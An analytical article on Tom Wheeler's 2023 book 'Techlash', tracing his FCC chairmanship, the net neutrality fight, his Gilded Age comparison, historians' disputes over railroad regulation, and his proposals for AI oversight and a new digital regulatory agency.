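# Tom Wheeler's "Techlash: Who Makes the Rules in the Digital Gilded Age?" (2023)

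## Tom Wheeler and the origins of the book, 2013 to 2023

*Techlash: Who Makes the Rules in the Digital Gilded Age?* is a book about regulating large technology companies by Tom Wheeler, who from 2013 to 2017 chaired the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and communications networks. Brookings Institution Press, the publishing arm of a Washington think tank, released it on October 15, 2023. "Techlash" is a common name for the public and political backlash against these companies. The book compares the present with the Gilded Age, the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries in the United States, when railroads and industry created great fortunes and monopolies. According to the publisher's summary, new technology in both periods produced great wealth with essentially no supervision, and the digital economy now needs more agile oversight than the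 industrial era left behind. The Publishers Weekly review notes that Wheeler calls the biggest companies "pseudo-governments" because they set rules for the public as a government would. Wheeler wants a new federal agency to set those rules instead.

### From industry lobbyist to regulator

Wheeler came to the FCC from the industries it regulates. He ran the cable television trade association, NCTA, and later its wireless counterpart, CTIA, and he started or helped start several cable, wireless and video companies. According to his Brookings profile, *Tom Wheeler*, he is the only person in both the cable and the wireless halls of fame, which led President Obama to call him "the Bo Jackson of telecom", after the athlete who played both baseball and football professionally. The biographical note to *How Our Last Gilded Age Can Help Us Thrive Today*, Wheeler's short summary of the book, also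 mentions a partnership in a venture capital firm.

Two lobbying campaigns from those years became part of his later case for regulation. In the early 1980s each city set its own terms for cable operators, covering prices, programming and the city's share of the revenue. The operators asked Congress for a single federal law and got the Cable Act of 1984. About a decade later the young cellular industry made a similar bargain. State commissions had to approve every change in its prices and services. To escape state control, the industry accepted federal regulation as a common carrier, a business that must serve all customers without discrimination. Both industries then grew fast. In *Time to Fix It*, a paper written at Harvard in 2018, Wheeler urged the internet companies to seek the same kind of regulatory certainty.

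Wheeler's parallel between Google and Facebook and the earlier cable and cellular firms is weaker than he makes it. The cable and cellular firms asked for federal law because they already faced rules they disliked, while Google and Facebook had few American rules to escape. Wheeler answers in the paper that rules were coming anyway, from the European Union and from the 31 state legislatures that had considered bills in the previous year.

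His past made him a suspect choice for chairman. Protesters gathered in his driveway with a "Save the internet!" banner, and the comedian John Oliver compared the appointment to needing a babysitter and hiring a dingo. Oliver's viewers then sent the FCC so many complaints that its website crashed. In *Tom Wheeler* (2021), a *Columbia Journalism Review* profile, he remembers the scrutiny as "a bucket of cold water to the face". Oliver later called him a "good dingo".

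### The Open Internet Order and its repeal

The protesters wanted net neutrality, the rule that internet access providers must carry all lawful traffic without discrimination. A company that sells both television and broadband has a reason to slow down a video service that competes with its own channels, and any provider could charge websites for a faster route to its customers. The FCC had tried twice to forbid such conduct and lost in court both times, in 2010 and 2014. It lost the first case because it had failed to cite any statute that gave it the power, according to a later court opinion reproduced on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

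The trouble lay in how the agency classified broadband. American communications law has a category called "telecommunications service", which falls under Title II of the Communications Act and carries the duties of a common carrier, and another called "information service", which the FCC regulates lightly. Broadband sat in the second. Wheeler's FCC first proposed, in May 2014, to leave open the question of moving it and to adopt a ban on blocking plus a test of "commercially reasonable" behavior. Nearly 4 million comments came in. The final order, the FCC's *Protecting and Promoting the Open Internet* (2015), went a good deal further. It moved broadband into Title II and banned three practices outright:

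- blocking lawful content, applications or services
- throttling, meaning slowing or degrading particular traffic
- paid prioritization, in which a provider favors the traffic of whoever pays, or of its own affiliates

A catch-all standard banned other unreasonable interference between users and the services they wanted to reach. At the same time, the agency set aside 27 provisions of Title II and more than 700 of its own rules, and said it did not intend to set prices across the industry.

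The commissioners adopted the order by three votes to two on February 26, 2015 (Fortune, 2015). IEEE-USA InSight quoted Wheeler calling it "the proudest day of my public policy life". This time the legal basis held up in court. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected every challenge to the order, including one under the First Amendment, by two votes to one on June 14, 2016, according to the library association ARL.

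President Trump made Ajit Pai, who had opposed the net neutrality order as a commissioner, chairman of the FCC, and on December 14, 2017 the agency repealed the order, again by a vote of three to two. Ortutay and Arbel (2017), in *The FCC repeals net neutrality rules*, wrote that providers were now free to slow or block websites and apps, or to charge more for speed. The repeal order, the FCC's *Restoring Internet Freedom* (2018), returned broadband to the lightly regulated category and kept only the requirement that providers publish how they manage their networks. The agency reasoned that disclosure was enough to protect openness and that the costs of conduct rules outweighed their benefits.

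Both sides cited investment figures. Pai's FCC said that spending on broadband networks fell by more than 5.6 percent under Title II. Wheeler's FCC had pointed to $212 billion of investment in the three years after an earlier set of neutrality rules. Neither figure is strong evidence of the rules' effect, because spending depends on many other things. The earlier rules also did not involve Title II, the step that providers most objected to, so the $212 billion figure cannot show how Title II affects investment.

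Net neutrality was the best known of the reversals, though not the first. In October 2016 the FCC had issued privacy rules to give customers more control over how broadband companies share their information, such as browsing habits. Congress struck the rules down the next spring using the Congressional Review Act, a law that lets it cancel recent regulations. The House voted 215 to 205 and the Senate 50 to 48, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Congress Repeals FCC 2016 Privacy Order via Congressional Review Act*. Trump signed the repeal on April 3, 2017. The rules had not yet taken effect, as Superville noted in *Trump signs bill blocking online privacy regulation* (2017), so customers lost a protection they had been about to get. The repeal had a more lasting effect on the FCC because it also bars the agency from adopting anything "substantially similar", as New America's *President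 Trump Wipes Out Internet Privacy Rules* (2017) pointed out.

The cybersecurity measures were smaller, and neither was binding. Two days before Wheeler left office, FCC staff published a white paper on reducing cyber risk, and the agency had also opened an inquiry into the security of the coming 5G wireless networks. Pai withdrew both within weeks. In *FCC Chairman Pai Statement On Revoking Midnight Regulations* (2017), he gave the procedural reason that they were last-minute actions without the support of a majority of commissioners. In *Cybersecurity is not something; it is everything*, Wheeler still considered the withdrawals serious and called the inquiry a rare opportunity to build security into the 5G standard from the start. He also counted the two larger repeals as losses for cybersecurity. Those repeals ended the privacy rules' requirement that companies safeguard the customer data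 they held, and the requirement to secure their networks that came with common carrier status.

"It was painful," he told CJR.

### What the FCC could do and the FTC could not

When Pai's FCC gave up its authority over broadband conduct, it said that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, would take over. The FTC may not police common carriers, so the 2015 order had removed broadband providers from its jurisdiction. The repeal restored that jurisdiction, as a legal note on JD Supra explained. Pai's supporters could fairly say that one agency would now protect consumers across the whole internet economy.

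Wheeler's objection concerns how the FTC regulates. The FCC can write a rule that binds an entire industry before anyone has suffered harm. The FTC mostly brings cases against individual companies for "unfair or deceptive" practices that have already happened, and it had concluded that it lacked the statutory power to make broad rules for the future. In Wheeler's account, its privacy work had narrowed to checking whether companies kept to their own published policies. If that is right, companies largely write the standard by which the FTC will judge them, and they can reduce their risk of violating it by promising less.

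But the FCC was also limited, because its authority covered only the networks, and this matters for the direction Wheeler took next. Even at the height of his chairmanship, he could tell Comcast how to treat Google's traffic but could not tell Google how to treat its users. The agency that did have authority over the platforms had weaker tools than the FCC.

### The 2018 lecture

After leaving office, Wheeler spent three months at the Aspen Institute, which he called "a fermentation process", and then took up posts at Brookings and Harvard. *Time to Fix It* came out of the Harvard fellowship. It already contains much of the book's argument, including the comparison with the Gilded Age, but it mainly addresses company leaders and invites them to help write the rules before others do.

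A few months later, on November 15, 2018, Wheeler gave the annual Annenberg Lecture at the University of Pennsylvania. Its title was "Who Makes the Rules in the New Gilded Age?", according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Former FCC Chairman Tom Wheeler Delivers 2018 Annenberg Lecture*. Wheeler later adapted the question for the book's subtitle.

In the text that Brookings published, Wheeler says that companies make the rules for both the networks and the platforms. The network companies do so because the FCC stopped in December 2017, and the platform companies because no agency ever did. He notes with some irritation that the platforms supported the Open Internet Order, which stopped the networks from shutting them out, and then opposed similar openness for the data they had collected. Still, he doesn't treat them as villains. He says that nobody expects them to behave like the Red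 Cross, and that they followed their economic interest in the absence of oversight.

Wheeler bases his remedy on two duties from the common law, the body of principles that English and American judges built up case by case over several centuries.

The first is the duty of care, the idea behind negligence law, which requires anyone carrying on an activity to take reasonable steps to foresee and reduce the harm it might do. Wheeler applies it to the handling of personal data by both networks and platforms. A company should consider how a product will affect privacy while designing it, disclose what data it collects and who gets it, and collect only what the user has agreed to in advance. Disclosure alone is not enough, in his view, and a user's consent is a poor defense if nobody could have read the policy. He cites Carnegie Mellon researchers, who found that the privacy policies of the 75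 most popular websites had a median length of 2,514 words, and that an average American would need 76 eight-hour days to read the policies of all the sites he or she visits in a year.

The common-law duty to deal addresses bottlenecks. A medieval traveler who came to a river had one ferry, and at nightfall perhaps one inn, so the law required the ferryman and the innkeeper to serve all comers, though they could charge for the service. Wheeler compares networks to the ferryman because they carry things across, and on this reading net neutrality is the ferryman's duty applied to data. He compares platforms to the innkeeper, who could not withhold the food he had gathered and prepared from travelers who needed it. Wheeler says platforms likewise may not hoard the data they have gathered, because the rest of the digital economy needs it.

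The ferryman comparison is stronger than the innkeeper one. American law had already extended the ferryman's duty to railroads, telegraphs and telephones, and an internet provider does much the same job. An innkeeper had to serve travelers, who were his customers, but he had no obligation to supply the inn across the road. Wheeler's demand on the platforms is closer to requiring the latter, since the people shut out from their data are chiefly competitors. The two duties are also in tension, because the data a platform would have to share under the second is largely the personal information it would have to protect under the first. In the lecture, Wheeler suggests letting users move their own data to another service, but he does not say how much of the bottleneck that would remove.

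The lecture also does not name an enforcer. It says that government must turn the duties into binding rules, but not which part of government should do so. In August 2020, Wheeler and two colleagues proposed a new agency for this, built around the same two principles.

### The plan of the book

Wheeler published another book, *From Gutenberg to Google*, in 2019. It is a history of communication networks, from the printing press through the railroad and the telegraph to the internet, and ends near the point where *Techlash* begins. In a talk about the book at the Carnegie Council, a New York ethics institute, Wheeler said that the rules made for industrial capitalism were "probably no longer adequate" for internet capitalism. The Carnegie Council published the transcript as *From Gutenberg to Google* (2019). Kirkus Reviews, in its review *Techlash*, calls the 2023 book a follow-up.

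It is fairly short, with 231 numbered pages after the front matter in the library record for Wheeler's *Techlash*. Wheeler divides it into four sections and twelve chapters:

| Section | Chapters |
|---|---|
| One: Our Moment in History | 1. Echoes of the Gilded Age; 2. This Is Not the "Fourth Industrial Revolution"; 3. Closing the Open Internet; 4. You Ain't Seen Nothin' Yet! |
| Two: Who Makes the Rules? | 5. When Innovators Make the Rules; 6. The World's Greatest Business Model; 7. Where Is the Watchdog? |
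| Three: Reasserting the Public Interest | 8. Designing Behavioral Expectations; 9. Privacy by Design; 10. Competition by Design; 11. Truth and Trust by Design |
| Four: Consequences We Control | 12. Time to Make History Again |

The lecture's question became the title of the book's second section, and the lecture's two concerns, privacy and competition, each have a chapter in the third. The chapter "Truth and Trust by Design" covers a subject for which the lecture had proposed no separate duty. In the fuller contents list, artificial intelligence is the second of two parts in chapter 4, after one on the metaverse, the shared virtual worlds that technology companies were then promoting.

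## The comparison of two Gilded Ages and the claim that companies make the rules

Wheeler's own summary of the book presents its historical argument in four steps. First, a new technology opens a field of activity that existing rules do not cover. The innovators who enter it then write the rules themselves, because they see its potential before anyone else does. Eventually, those rules conflict with other people's rights and the public interest. Finally, the public responds through government.

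Wheeler took the core of this comparison from the historian John Steele Gordon. In the text of his 2018 lecture, *Who makes the rules in the new Gilded Age?* (Brookings), he quotes Gordon on "an old pattern in American economic history". Entrepreneurs first make enormous fortunes in new and largely unregulated niches, and then the effects of what they have built conflict with the public interest and the rights of others. The quoted pattern doesn't include the public's response, so Wheeler has to draw that from the history itself, and historians disagree most about that part.

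### From the railroad to the platform

Mark Twain and Charles Dudley Warner named the Gilded Age in an 1873 novel. Gilding is a thin layer of gold over something cheaper, and Wheeler likes the image because the period's new products were real improvements that hid a good deal of harm. He draws many parallels with today, including cheaper goods, a faster pace of life, ruined local businesses, monopolies, wide gaps in wealth and even fake news. In an interview with the history podcast Western Civ, he mentions a medical journal article of the period that blamed the strain of modern life on the railroad, the steam printing press, the telegraph and the increasing rights of women.

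The railroad matters most to the comparison. Before it, factories had to be near their raw materials and sold most of their goods locally. Wheeler describes the ceremonial first run of the line from Chicago toward the Mississippi, when a farmer asked whether the train could take his wagonload of wheat into the city. Once trains could carry grain, coal and livestock, production moved to a few large centers. Gustavus Swift's refrigerated railroad car of 1878 let him slaughter cattle at scale in Chicago and ship only the edible parts, which undercut local butchers across the country. In the lecture, Wheeler compares this to Google's effect on local advertising.

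Both the Gilded Age and the digital economy have two kinds of giant, the networks and the companies that use them. This complicates the lesson a little, because the first federal regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission, dealt with railroads, whose closest modern equivalents are Comcast and Verizon. Google and Facebook are closer to Swift's company, so the antitrust and food laws are better precedents for regulating them.

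For monopoly, Wheeler offers market figures. A commentary that he published the day after the book came out, Brookings' *Big Tech won. Now what?* (2023), gave these for October 2023:

- Google handled 92 percent of all search queries, and its Android system ran 71 percent of the world's smartphones.
- Microsoft had 70 percent of computer operating systems worldwide.
- Apple had 55 percent of smartphone sales in the United States.
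- Amazon had 39 percent of American online retail.
- Meta reached 77 percent of the world's internet users with at least one of its products.

These numbers do not all measure the same thing. Google's share of search looks like a monopoly. Amazon's share leaves most of the market to other sellers. Meta's figure measures reach, and a person counted as an Instagram user may spend more time on a competitor's app. "Dominance" is a fair word for the group, but its degree varies a lot.

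The two periods are closer in inequality. According to the lecture, the top tenth of earners took more than 45 percent of American income at the height of the first Gilded Age and more than 50 percent in recent years. Economists still compare the periods, and Krugman (2026), in *Meet the New Bosses, Worse Than the Old Bosses*, calls the second Gilded Age "much uglier than the first". But living conditions can differ even when income shares are similar. The labor historian Leon Fink, quoted in History News Network's *Lessons From the Gilded Age* (2018), points out that the first explosion of wealth came when the welfare state was immature or even invisible. Income shares also don't show how much of the gap technology companies caused.

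The newspaper parallel is the most interesting, partly because it breaks the pattern, with the remedy coming from inside the trade rather than from Congress. The steam press made thick papers full of advertising possible, and Wheeler says publishers such as William Randolph Hearst and Joseph Pulitzer did not much care whether a story was true if it sold copies. Social media companies also make money by holding attention and selling advertising. In 1922 a group of newspaper editors formed a professional society, which published a code of ethics a year later that called for truthfulness. Wheeler admires the editors for challenging the business that employed them, and worries that algorithms now select what people see and "have no moral compass". He is right about the algorithms, but people at the companies still decide what the algorithms should reward, and they could in principle do what the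 editors did.

### "We make the rules"

Wheeler compares the remark by J. P. Morgan, the financier of the railroads and steel, that men who own property "can do what they like with it" with Mark Zuckerberg's instruction to his staff at Facebook to "move fast and break things". Wheeler takes both men to mean that they make the rules from now on. In Wheeler's reading, Zuckerberg was breaking the expectations about behavior that had kept things stable for a century, and moving fast so that new habits would stick before anyone understood their consequences.

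Morgan was plainly claiming a right, but Zuckerberg's motto is harder to read that way. Mike Godwin, a lawyer then at the R Street Institute think tank, takes it as advice to learn by making mistakes quickly, and compares it to the philosopher Karl Popper's view of how science advances. Godwin was writing in Techdirt's *Here Comes The Attempt To Reframe Silicon Valley As Modern Robber Barons*, an attack on an earlier author, Jonathan Taplin, who had used the same quotation. Godwin's reading fits the motto at least as well as Wheeler's, but it doesn't settle much, because a company can set rules for millions of people without intending to, and its mistakes often affect people other than those who learn from them.

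Wheeler uses the word "pseudo-government" in two senses. In his summary of the book, companies take on "pseudo-government roles" when they make policies on their own that favor their business over the public interest. *Demanding an Open Internet*, his essay from earlier in 2023, applies the word to companies that use their money and political weight to stop the elected government from acting. Wheeler cites a reported $100 million or more of advertising against regulation in 2021 and 2022. The claim that companies make the rules depends on the first sense, because the second describes lobbying, which plenty of industries do without governing anybody.

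Wheeler means practical rules. A platform decides what it collects about its users, whether a competing service may connect to it, and which news a person sees first, and it can change any of this when it likes. Shops also set terms for their customers, but nobody calls them governments because their customers can easily leave. Someone who quits a social network loses touch with the friends who stay, because the companies have built their services without interoperability, which would let users of one service communicate with users of another. Wheeler says this design holds people captive. The word "captive" fits a social network better than a search engine, which a user can replace in seconds, even though Google's market share is the largest figure on his list.

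### The data business model

Wheeler explains "the world's greatest business model", as the book calls it, in *Demanding an Open Internet*, as a chain reaction:

1. A company collects personal information, often without permission, and treats it as its own asset.
2. It keeps that information from competitors, who then cannot match its knowledge of the same people.
3. It uses the information to choose which advertisements, posts and news each person sees.
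4. The person's response produces more information, and the process starts again.

The company sells targeting. An advertiser pays to reach people who are likely to buy running shoes, for example, and the company keeps the data that identifies them. Keeping the data is worth more than selling it, because a buyer could become a competitor.

The profits come from low costs. Ford must buy and assemble a new set of parts for every truck it builds, but Facebook serves each new user with existing software and a network that somebody else built, so its marginal cost, meaning the cost of serving one more person, is close to zero. False or enraging material also spreads under this model because the company wants people to stay and see more advertisements, and whatever agitates them tends to keep them there.

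This describes Google and Meta well. It fits the other three companies on Wheeler's list less well, since Apple mostly sells devices, Microsoft sells software and computing services, and Amazon sells goods. For all three, personal data is more an aid to the business than the product. The low cost also applies only to each additional user. Serving the first user is very expensive, and the computing power behind AI raises the cost of serving later ones.

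### Why Wheeler rejects the "Fourth Industrial Revolution"

The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, popularized the phrase "Fourth Industrial Revolution" for the present wave of technology. Wheeler gives a whole chapter to rejecting it. To call the digital economy a further stage of industry, he told Western Civ, starts the discussion of what to do about it on the wrong foot. His reasons begin with what companies own:

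| Industrial assets, such as a ton of coal | Digital assets, such as code or data |
|---|---|
| Hard: "things you could stub your toe on" | Soft: ones and zeros |
| Use destroys them | Users can run the same code again and again |
| Each unit is expensive | One more use costs almost nothing |
| Rivalrous: if one person has the coal, another does not | Non-rivalrous: many people can use the same file at once |
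| Use leaves nothing to build on | Use creates new data, which can improve the product or start another |

The two eras also differ in how companies make their products. An industrial company ran a pipeline that turned materials into a finished product step by step. A digital platform makes its product by pairing sets of information, such as what it knows about a person and an advertiser's message. Wheeler adds that industry replaced or extended muscle, while digital technology does the same for thinking. He concludes that regulation designed for factories would fail to address what is new and would slow innovation.

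Most of the contrasts in the table are sound, but they depend on Wheeler's choice of coal as his example. The railroad, which supplies his best parallels, looks much more like a digital business. A train does not use up the track, one more carload on a half-empty train costs the company little, and nearly all the expense comes before the first customer. The telephone network worked similarly. Economists have long known that such businesses tend toward either monopoly or ruinous price wars. On this point, the first Gilded Age is a better guide to platforms than Wheeler's table suggests.

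Data differs from track in one way that matters for policy. A railroad that lets a competitor's train onto a stretch of line can't run its own train there at the same moment, but a platform that shares a file still has the file and loses only exclusive access to it. Hoarding data is therefore a choice, and a rule could change it with less loss to the company than railroads would have faced from sharing track.

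### Thirty-nine years

In *Rebalancing the public and private interest, a regulatory opportunity*, a guest article for the consultancy Strand Consult, Wheeler traces the public's response from 1867, when he says farmers founded the Grange as a counterweight to the railroads that were abusing them. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887, but it gained real enforcement powers only in 1906, with Theodore Roosevelt's help. Congress also passed the Sherman Antitrust Act in 1890, the Pure Food and Drug Act in 1906, and both the Clayton Antitrust Act and the law that created the FTC in 1914.

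Wheeler finds some hope in the first Gilded Age. Railroads gave members of Congress free tickets and cash changed hands freely, yet populists and progressives still got their laws passed. If so corrupt a Congress could act, he argues, one that is merely deadlocked can too. That seems right, but reform took 39 years, from the founding of the Grange to the law of 1906.

Wheeler contrasts this with the speed of technology. The telephone took 125 years to connect a billion people, while Android took less than six. A government that needs 39 years to act would have done so less than a third of the way through the telephone's 125 years, but more than three decades after Android reached its billionth user.

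The comparison somewhat exaggerates the change. For most of that period, telephone companies had to run a wire to nearly every customer, while Android spread over existing mobile networks, largely to people who already had a phone. Still, nobody would defend a delay of 39 years today, and that is enough to support the book's call for faster oversight.

In the podcast *Former FCC Chair Tom Wheeler on AI Regulation* (2024), by Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues, Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, questioned whether older regulation was too slow for its own time. He said that technology changed enormously between the late nineteenth century and 1960, perhaps more than it is changing now, and asked Wheeler why the regulation of that era should be called sclerotic.

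Wheeler replied that the early agencies had copied the rigid management of the companies they oversaw. The agencies tended to wait for serious abuse before acting, and then acted slowly. He agreed that much had changed in those years, but said the change was slower than today's. Electricity, for instance, took about 40 years to come into wide use in factories.

The example of electricity shows that regulators used to have more time, but not that they used it badly or that their rules held industry back. It therefore doesn't quite address Rozenshtein's point, which was that industry did very well under those rules. Later in the conversation, Wheeler complained about working with old statutes, giving the example of the FCC's governing law, which Congress wrote in 1934, before television broadcasting existed. But the agency went on to regulate television under that law, so his example is also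 evidence that a broad statute can cover technology that didn't exist when it was written.

His timeline also conveniently stops before the later history of regulation, which Christine Wilson, then an FTC commissioner, took up in 2019. She compared new proposals for regulating platforms with the mid-century rules of the Interstate Commerce Commission and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which oversaw the airlines. Both agencies limited which related businesses a company could own, and Congress eventually abolished both. Wilson called the new ideas "old solutions to old complaints". Wheeler would probably agree with much of her criticism, since he doesn't want that style of regulation back either. The Gilded Age is therefore evidence that a public response is possible, but not that it will keep working well.

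### Was the field ever without rules?

Godwin's main objection to Taplin bears on the first step of Wheeler's argument. He says the technology giants grew up on telephone and telegraph networks that government had regulated heavily for generations, and that this regulation allowed everyone to leave alone the services that ran over those networks.

Wheeler agrees with half of this. He says that America Online could exist only because the telephone companies, as common carriers, had to give it access to their networks. He also notes that defense grants funded the ideas and protocols of the internet, and that Google's founders wrote their search algorithm while working on a National Science Foundation project at Stanford. The railroads had a similar start. Harrison (2009), in *The Troubled Subject of Railroad Regulation in the Progressive Era*, notes that they depended on privileges and sometimes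 subsidies from government, and that the law had long treated them as "affected with a public interest" and so open to supervision.

Government was already involved in both industries, but neither had effective rules for the conduct that later drew complaints, such as discriminatory freight rates in one and the collection of personal data in the other. Godwin's framework covered the wires but barely addressed what a platform may do with the information it gathers. The first step of Wheeler's argument holds in this narrower form, which also helps his case, because government has a better claim to set terms for industries it helped create.

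### Did the railroads want regulation?

The historian Gabriel Kolko offered the most damaging alternative to the fourth step. In *Railroads and Regulation, 1877-1916*, a reissue of a book from the 1960s, Kolko (2015) argued that the railroads themselves encouraged federal regulation as a remedy for two problems: recurring price wars kept their rates and profits unstable, and state legislatures and commissions treated them more harshly than Washington was likely to. Kolko also disputed that monopoly prevailed in the period. The libertarian writer Roy Childs, who built on his work, quotes him in *Big Business and the Rise of American Statism* as finding a trend "toward growing competition" in these decades, despite the many mergers.

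If Kolko is right, the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, the public's victory, was in good part a victory for the railroads. Wheeler can't easily dismiss this idea, because he himself lobbied for federal rules on behalf of the cable and cellular industries.

Other historians have disagreed with Kolko. Harbeson (1967), in *Railroads and Regulation, 1877–1916*, defended the older view that farmers and other shippers demanded protection and the railroads resisted it. Albro Martin's *Enterprise Denied* goes further. As the free-market blog MasterResource summarizes it, the regulation that expanded from 1906 strangled the railroads until the government had to take them over in 1917, an outcome the industry is unlikely to have wanted. Martin also accused Kolko of misrepresenting a key source. A critique on Econlib makes a similar charge about steel, saying Kolko read a company head's wish for clear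 legal guidance as a request for federal price controls. The historian Doris Kearns Goodwin, whom Wheeler quotes in his lecture, describes a "sweeping propaganda campaign" by the railroads against Roosevelt's bill.

Much of this disagreement comes from looking at different years. The railroads could well have preferred a weak federal commission to regulation by many hostile states in 1887, and still have fought hard when Congress proposed to strengthen the commission two decades later. Gordon, whom Wheeler cites as an authority, says that railroad regulation before Roosevelt was little more than political cover for letting the companies do as they pleased. That supports Kolko's view of the 1887 law, while the railroads' campaign against the later law supports Wheeler.

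The middle steps of Wheeler's argument hold up best. Innovators wrote the early rules in both periods, and those rules harmed other people, whatever Morgan and Zuckerberg intended. The evidence for the fourth step shows only that regulation can happen. It took decades, the regulated companies helped shape it, and the first agency it produced did little for the farmers for almost 20 years. For anyone proposing a new regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission of 1887 is as relevant a precedent as the stronger one of 1906.

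## What the book says about AI and what it proposes

Wheeler sees the decades that farmers waited for a working railroad regulator as a warning about AI. In his summary of the book, he says online platforms extend thinking as industry extended muscle, and he describes them as society's first contact with digital intelligence. He thinks the United States handled that contact badly and failed to solve problems with privacy, competition, and what he calls truth and trust. In his view, AI makes all three worse. At the book's launch in October 2023, he asked whether the country could deal with AI without dealing with those problems first.

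He had explained why that June in *The three challenges of AI regulation*, an essay for Brookings. Chatbots learn from enormous amounts of what people have written, filmed and said online, so AI gives companies a new reason to collect personal information. The companies that collect the most also have a head start in AI, because they already own the data and computers from their earlier services. Companies that never accepted an editor's responsibility for what they carry now have tools for producing convincing false images, audio and text.

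The part about competition needs some correction. OpenAI had no social network or search engine to draw on, yet its ChatGPT surprised Google in November 2022, as Wheeler notes in the same essay. He also cites GPT-4's reported trillion parameters as a sign of how much data it was trained on, but parameters are adjustable numbers inside the model and don't measure its training data. Computing power looks like a higher barrier than data. OpenAI got much of its computing power from Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in the company. By 2024, in the podcast by Frazier and colleagues, Wheeler was calling concentration in AI "really a hardware issue".

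Wheeler did not want to stop AI. In *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency*, an essay from April 2023, he says slowing AI is as futile as stopping the sunrise, and recalls that the Catholic Church failed to slow the printing press. The printing press comparison is somewhat weak, because the largest AI models need data centers, which are easier for a government to find than a printer's workshop.

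Wheeler sorts AI's effects by what the law can already do about them. He drew this division in the June essay and repeated it on the podcast:

- **Acts that are already illegal**, such as fraud and discrimination. A scammer can now imitate a relative's voice from three seconds of audio, but it is still fraud. Wheeler likes to quote Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, who said that there is no AI exemption to the laws on the books.
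- **Digital harms that Congress has neglected** for about 25 years, meaning the three unsolved problems. These need new rules.
- **Effects that nobody has foreseen.** These need an agency that can respond quickly.

His example of an unforeseen effect is that publishers and small sellers who depend on web traffic lose their customers if people ask a chatbot instead of searching the web. He gives less weight to AI escaping human control. He considers both this and people using AI to do harm real fears, but he thought a group of senators emphasized loss of control too much in their 2024 plan for AI policy.

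### Privacy, competition and truth "by design"

Wheeler, a former software executive, recalled on the podcast that the thrill was in getting something to work and that the effects never came up. His answer is "by design", a phrase in the titles of three of the book's chapters. It means that a company should deal with a product's effects while building it.

For privacy, he turns to Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, and wants to put her principles into law, according to the Publishers Weekly review. There are seven:

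1. Prevent privacy problems instead of repairing them afterward.
2. Make privacy the default setting.
3. Build privacy into the design.
4. Keep the product fully useful, without trading privacy against other goals.
5. Protect data from collection to deletion.
6. Keep practices open to inspection.
7. Put the user's interests first.

Of Cavoukian's principles, privacy by default matters most in practice. People who do nothing now usually end up sharing their data, whereas this principle would keep it private and require the company to ask for it. Nobody would then need to spend 76 working days a year reading privacy policies, the figure Wheeler cited in his 2018 lecture. But a company could still ask at every login until the user gives in, so the law would have to limit these requests too. Some of the other principles, such as putting the user first, are closer to aims than to rules a court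 could apply.

The book illustrates competition with a hypothetical social network for people who care about privacy, whose users can still communicate with friends on another platform. Suppose Ana wants to join it but her friend Ben is staying on Facebook. Today she would lose touch with him, so she probably stays too, even if she dislikes Facebook's data collection. With interoperability, the two services would share a common interface. Ana's network would pass her posts to Facebook, where Ben could read and answer them, and Facebook could no longer keep Ana just because her friends are there.

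Wheeler, Verveer and Kimmelman (2020) offered the telephone as a precedent in *New Digital Realities; New Oversight Solutions in the U.S.*, the Harvard paper that first set out the new agency. One of its appendices, *Regulatory Success In A Digital Environment* (2020), describes how the FCC let mobile customers keep their numbers when they changed carriers, a rule widely credited with increasing competition. It also quotes the economist Stanley Besen, who warned that sharing data is likely to be at least as complicated as connecting calls. Someone has to settle which data moves, how often, in what format and at what price.

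Ana's post still ends up on Facebook's computers, so Facebook can see whom she writes to and when, which is what she left to avoid. A rule would have to stop Facebook from using that information for anything except delivery. Money is also a problem, because even with interoperability, a network with little information about its users has little to offer advertisers.

The hardest subject is truth and trust, because the First Amendment leaves the government little room to decide what people may say. Wheeler would regulate process instead. On the podcast, where he spoke of "truths by design", he described meeting Melanie Dawes, the head of the British communications regulator Ofcom, who had to put the country's Online Safety Act into effect. Dawes could rule on particular posts or set a process for companies to follow when making their own decisions, and Wheeler favors the second approach. Ofcom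 began with children, which raised the questions of how a service knows that a user who claims to be 18 isn't 13, and what responsibility its builders have when it delivers harmful material to young girls. In the June essay, Wheeler also asks for labels on AI-made audio and video, and for companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI.

These are sensible measures, but they concern safety and disclosure more than truth. A platform could check every user's age and label every synthetic video, and still promote a false story written by a person because it holds attention. Wheeler acknowledged this on the podcast, saying, "I haven't got the answer here."

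### Frederick Taylor and the old agencies

Wheeler doesn't think the existing agencies can do this work, and he traces the problem to Frederick W. Taylor, the leading management theorist of the industrial era. Taylor wanted managers to standardize the method for each task and make every worker follow it. Wheeler thinks the early agencies copied this rigid management, and that this is why they dictate how a company must operate instead of what it must achieve. He wants an agency that works like a digital company, watching for changes in technology and the market and revising its rules as it goes. In an article for Strand Consult, he calls this "reverse Taylorism."

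The history behind this theory is shaky. Taylor published his main book in 1911, 24 years after Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission, so the first federal regulator can't have copied it. The theory also fits the FTC badly, because Wheeler criticizes that agency for waiting for individual cases, not for micromanaging. It best fits the FCC, which has a long history of controlling telephone companies in detail and which Wheeler knows from chairing it.

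His practical point doesn't depend on Taylor. In *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), another Brookings essay, he illustrates it with Tickle Me Elmo, a toy that giggled and talked when a child touched it. Elmo gave off a weak radio signal, so it had to meet FCC standards against interference, but the FCC had no say in how the company designed the toy. This is a behavioral standard in its simplest form. It was easy to write because engineers can measure radio interference with an instrument, and no similar instrument exists for trust.

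### How the agency would write and revise a standard

The publisher's description of the book calls for "agile, supervised, and enforced code setting". Wheeler gave the steps in the June 2023 essay:

1. The agency identifies a problem and sets a timetable.
2. It publishes a report that measures the problem and suggests remedies, which Wheeler compares to a prosecutor's brief.
3. A group of experts from industry, civil society and government drafts a behavioral standard.
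4. The agency approves the draft or edits it line by line.
5. The standard becomes binding, and the agency enforces it.
6. An advisory group tracks the results and reports new problems, and the process starts again.

"Techlash" takes as its model the mobile phone standard, which the industry has revised from 1G to 5G. But phone companies wanted a common standard because a phone that can't connect is worthless. Meta and a privacy group have no such shared interest, so a committee of the two might never agree.

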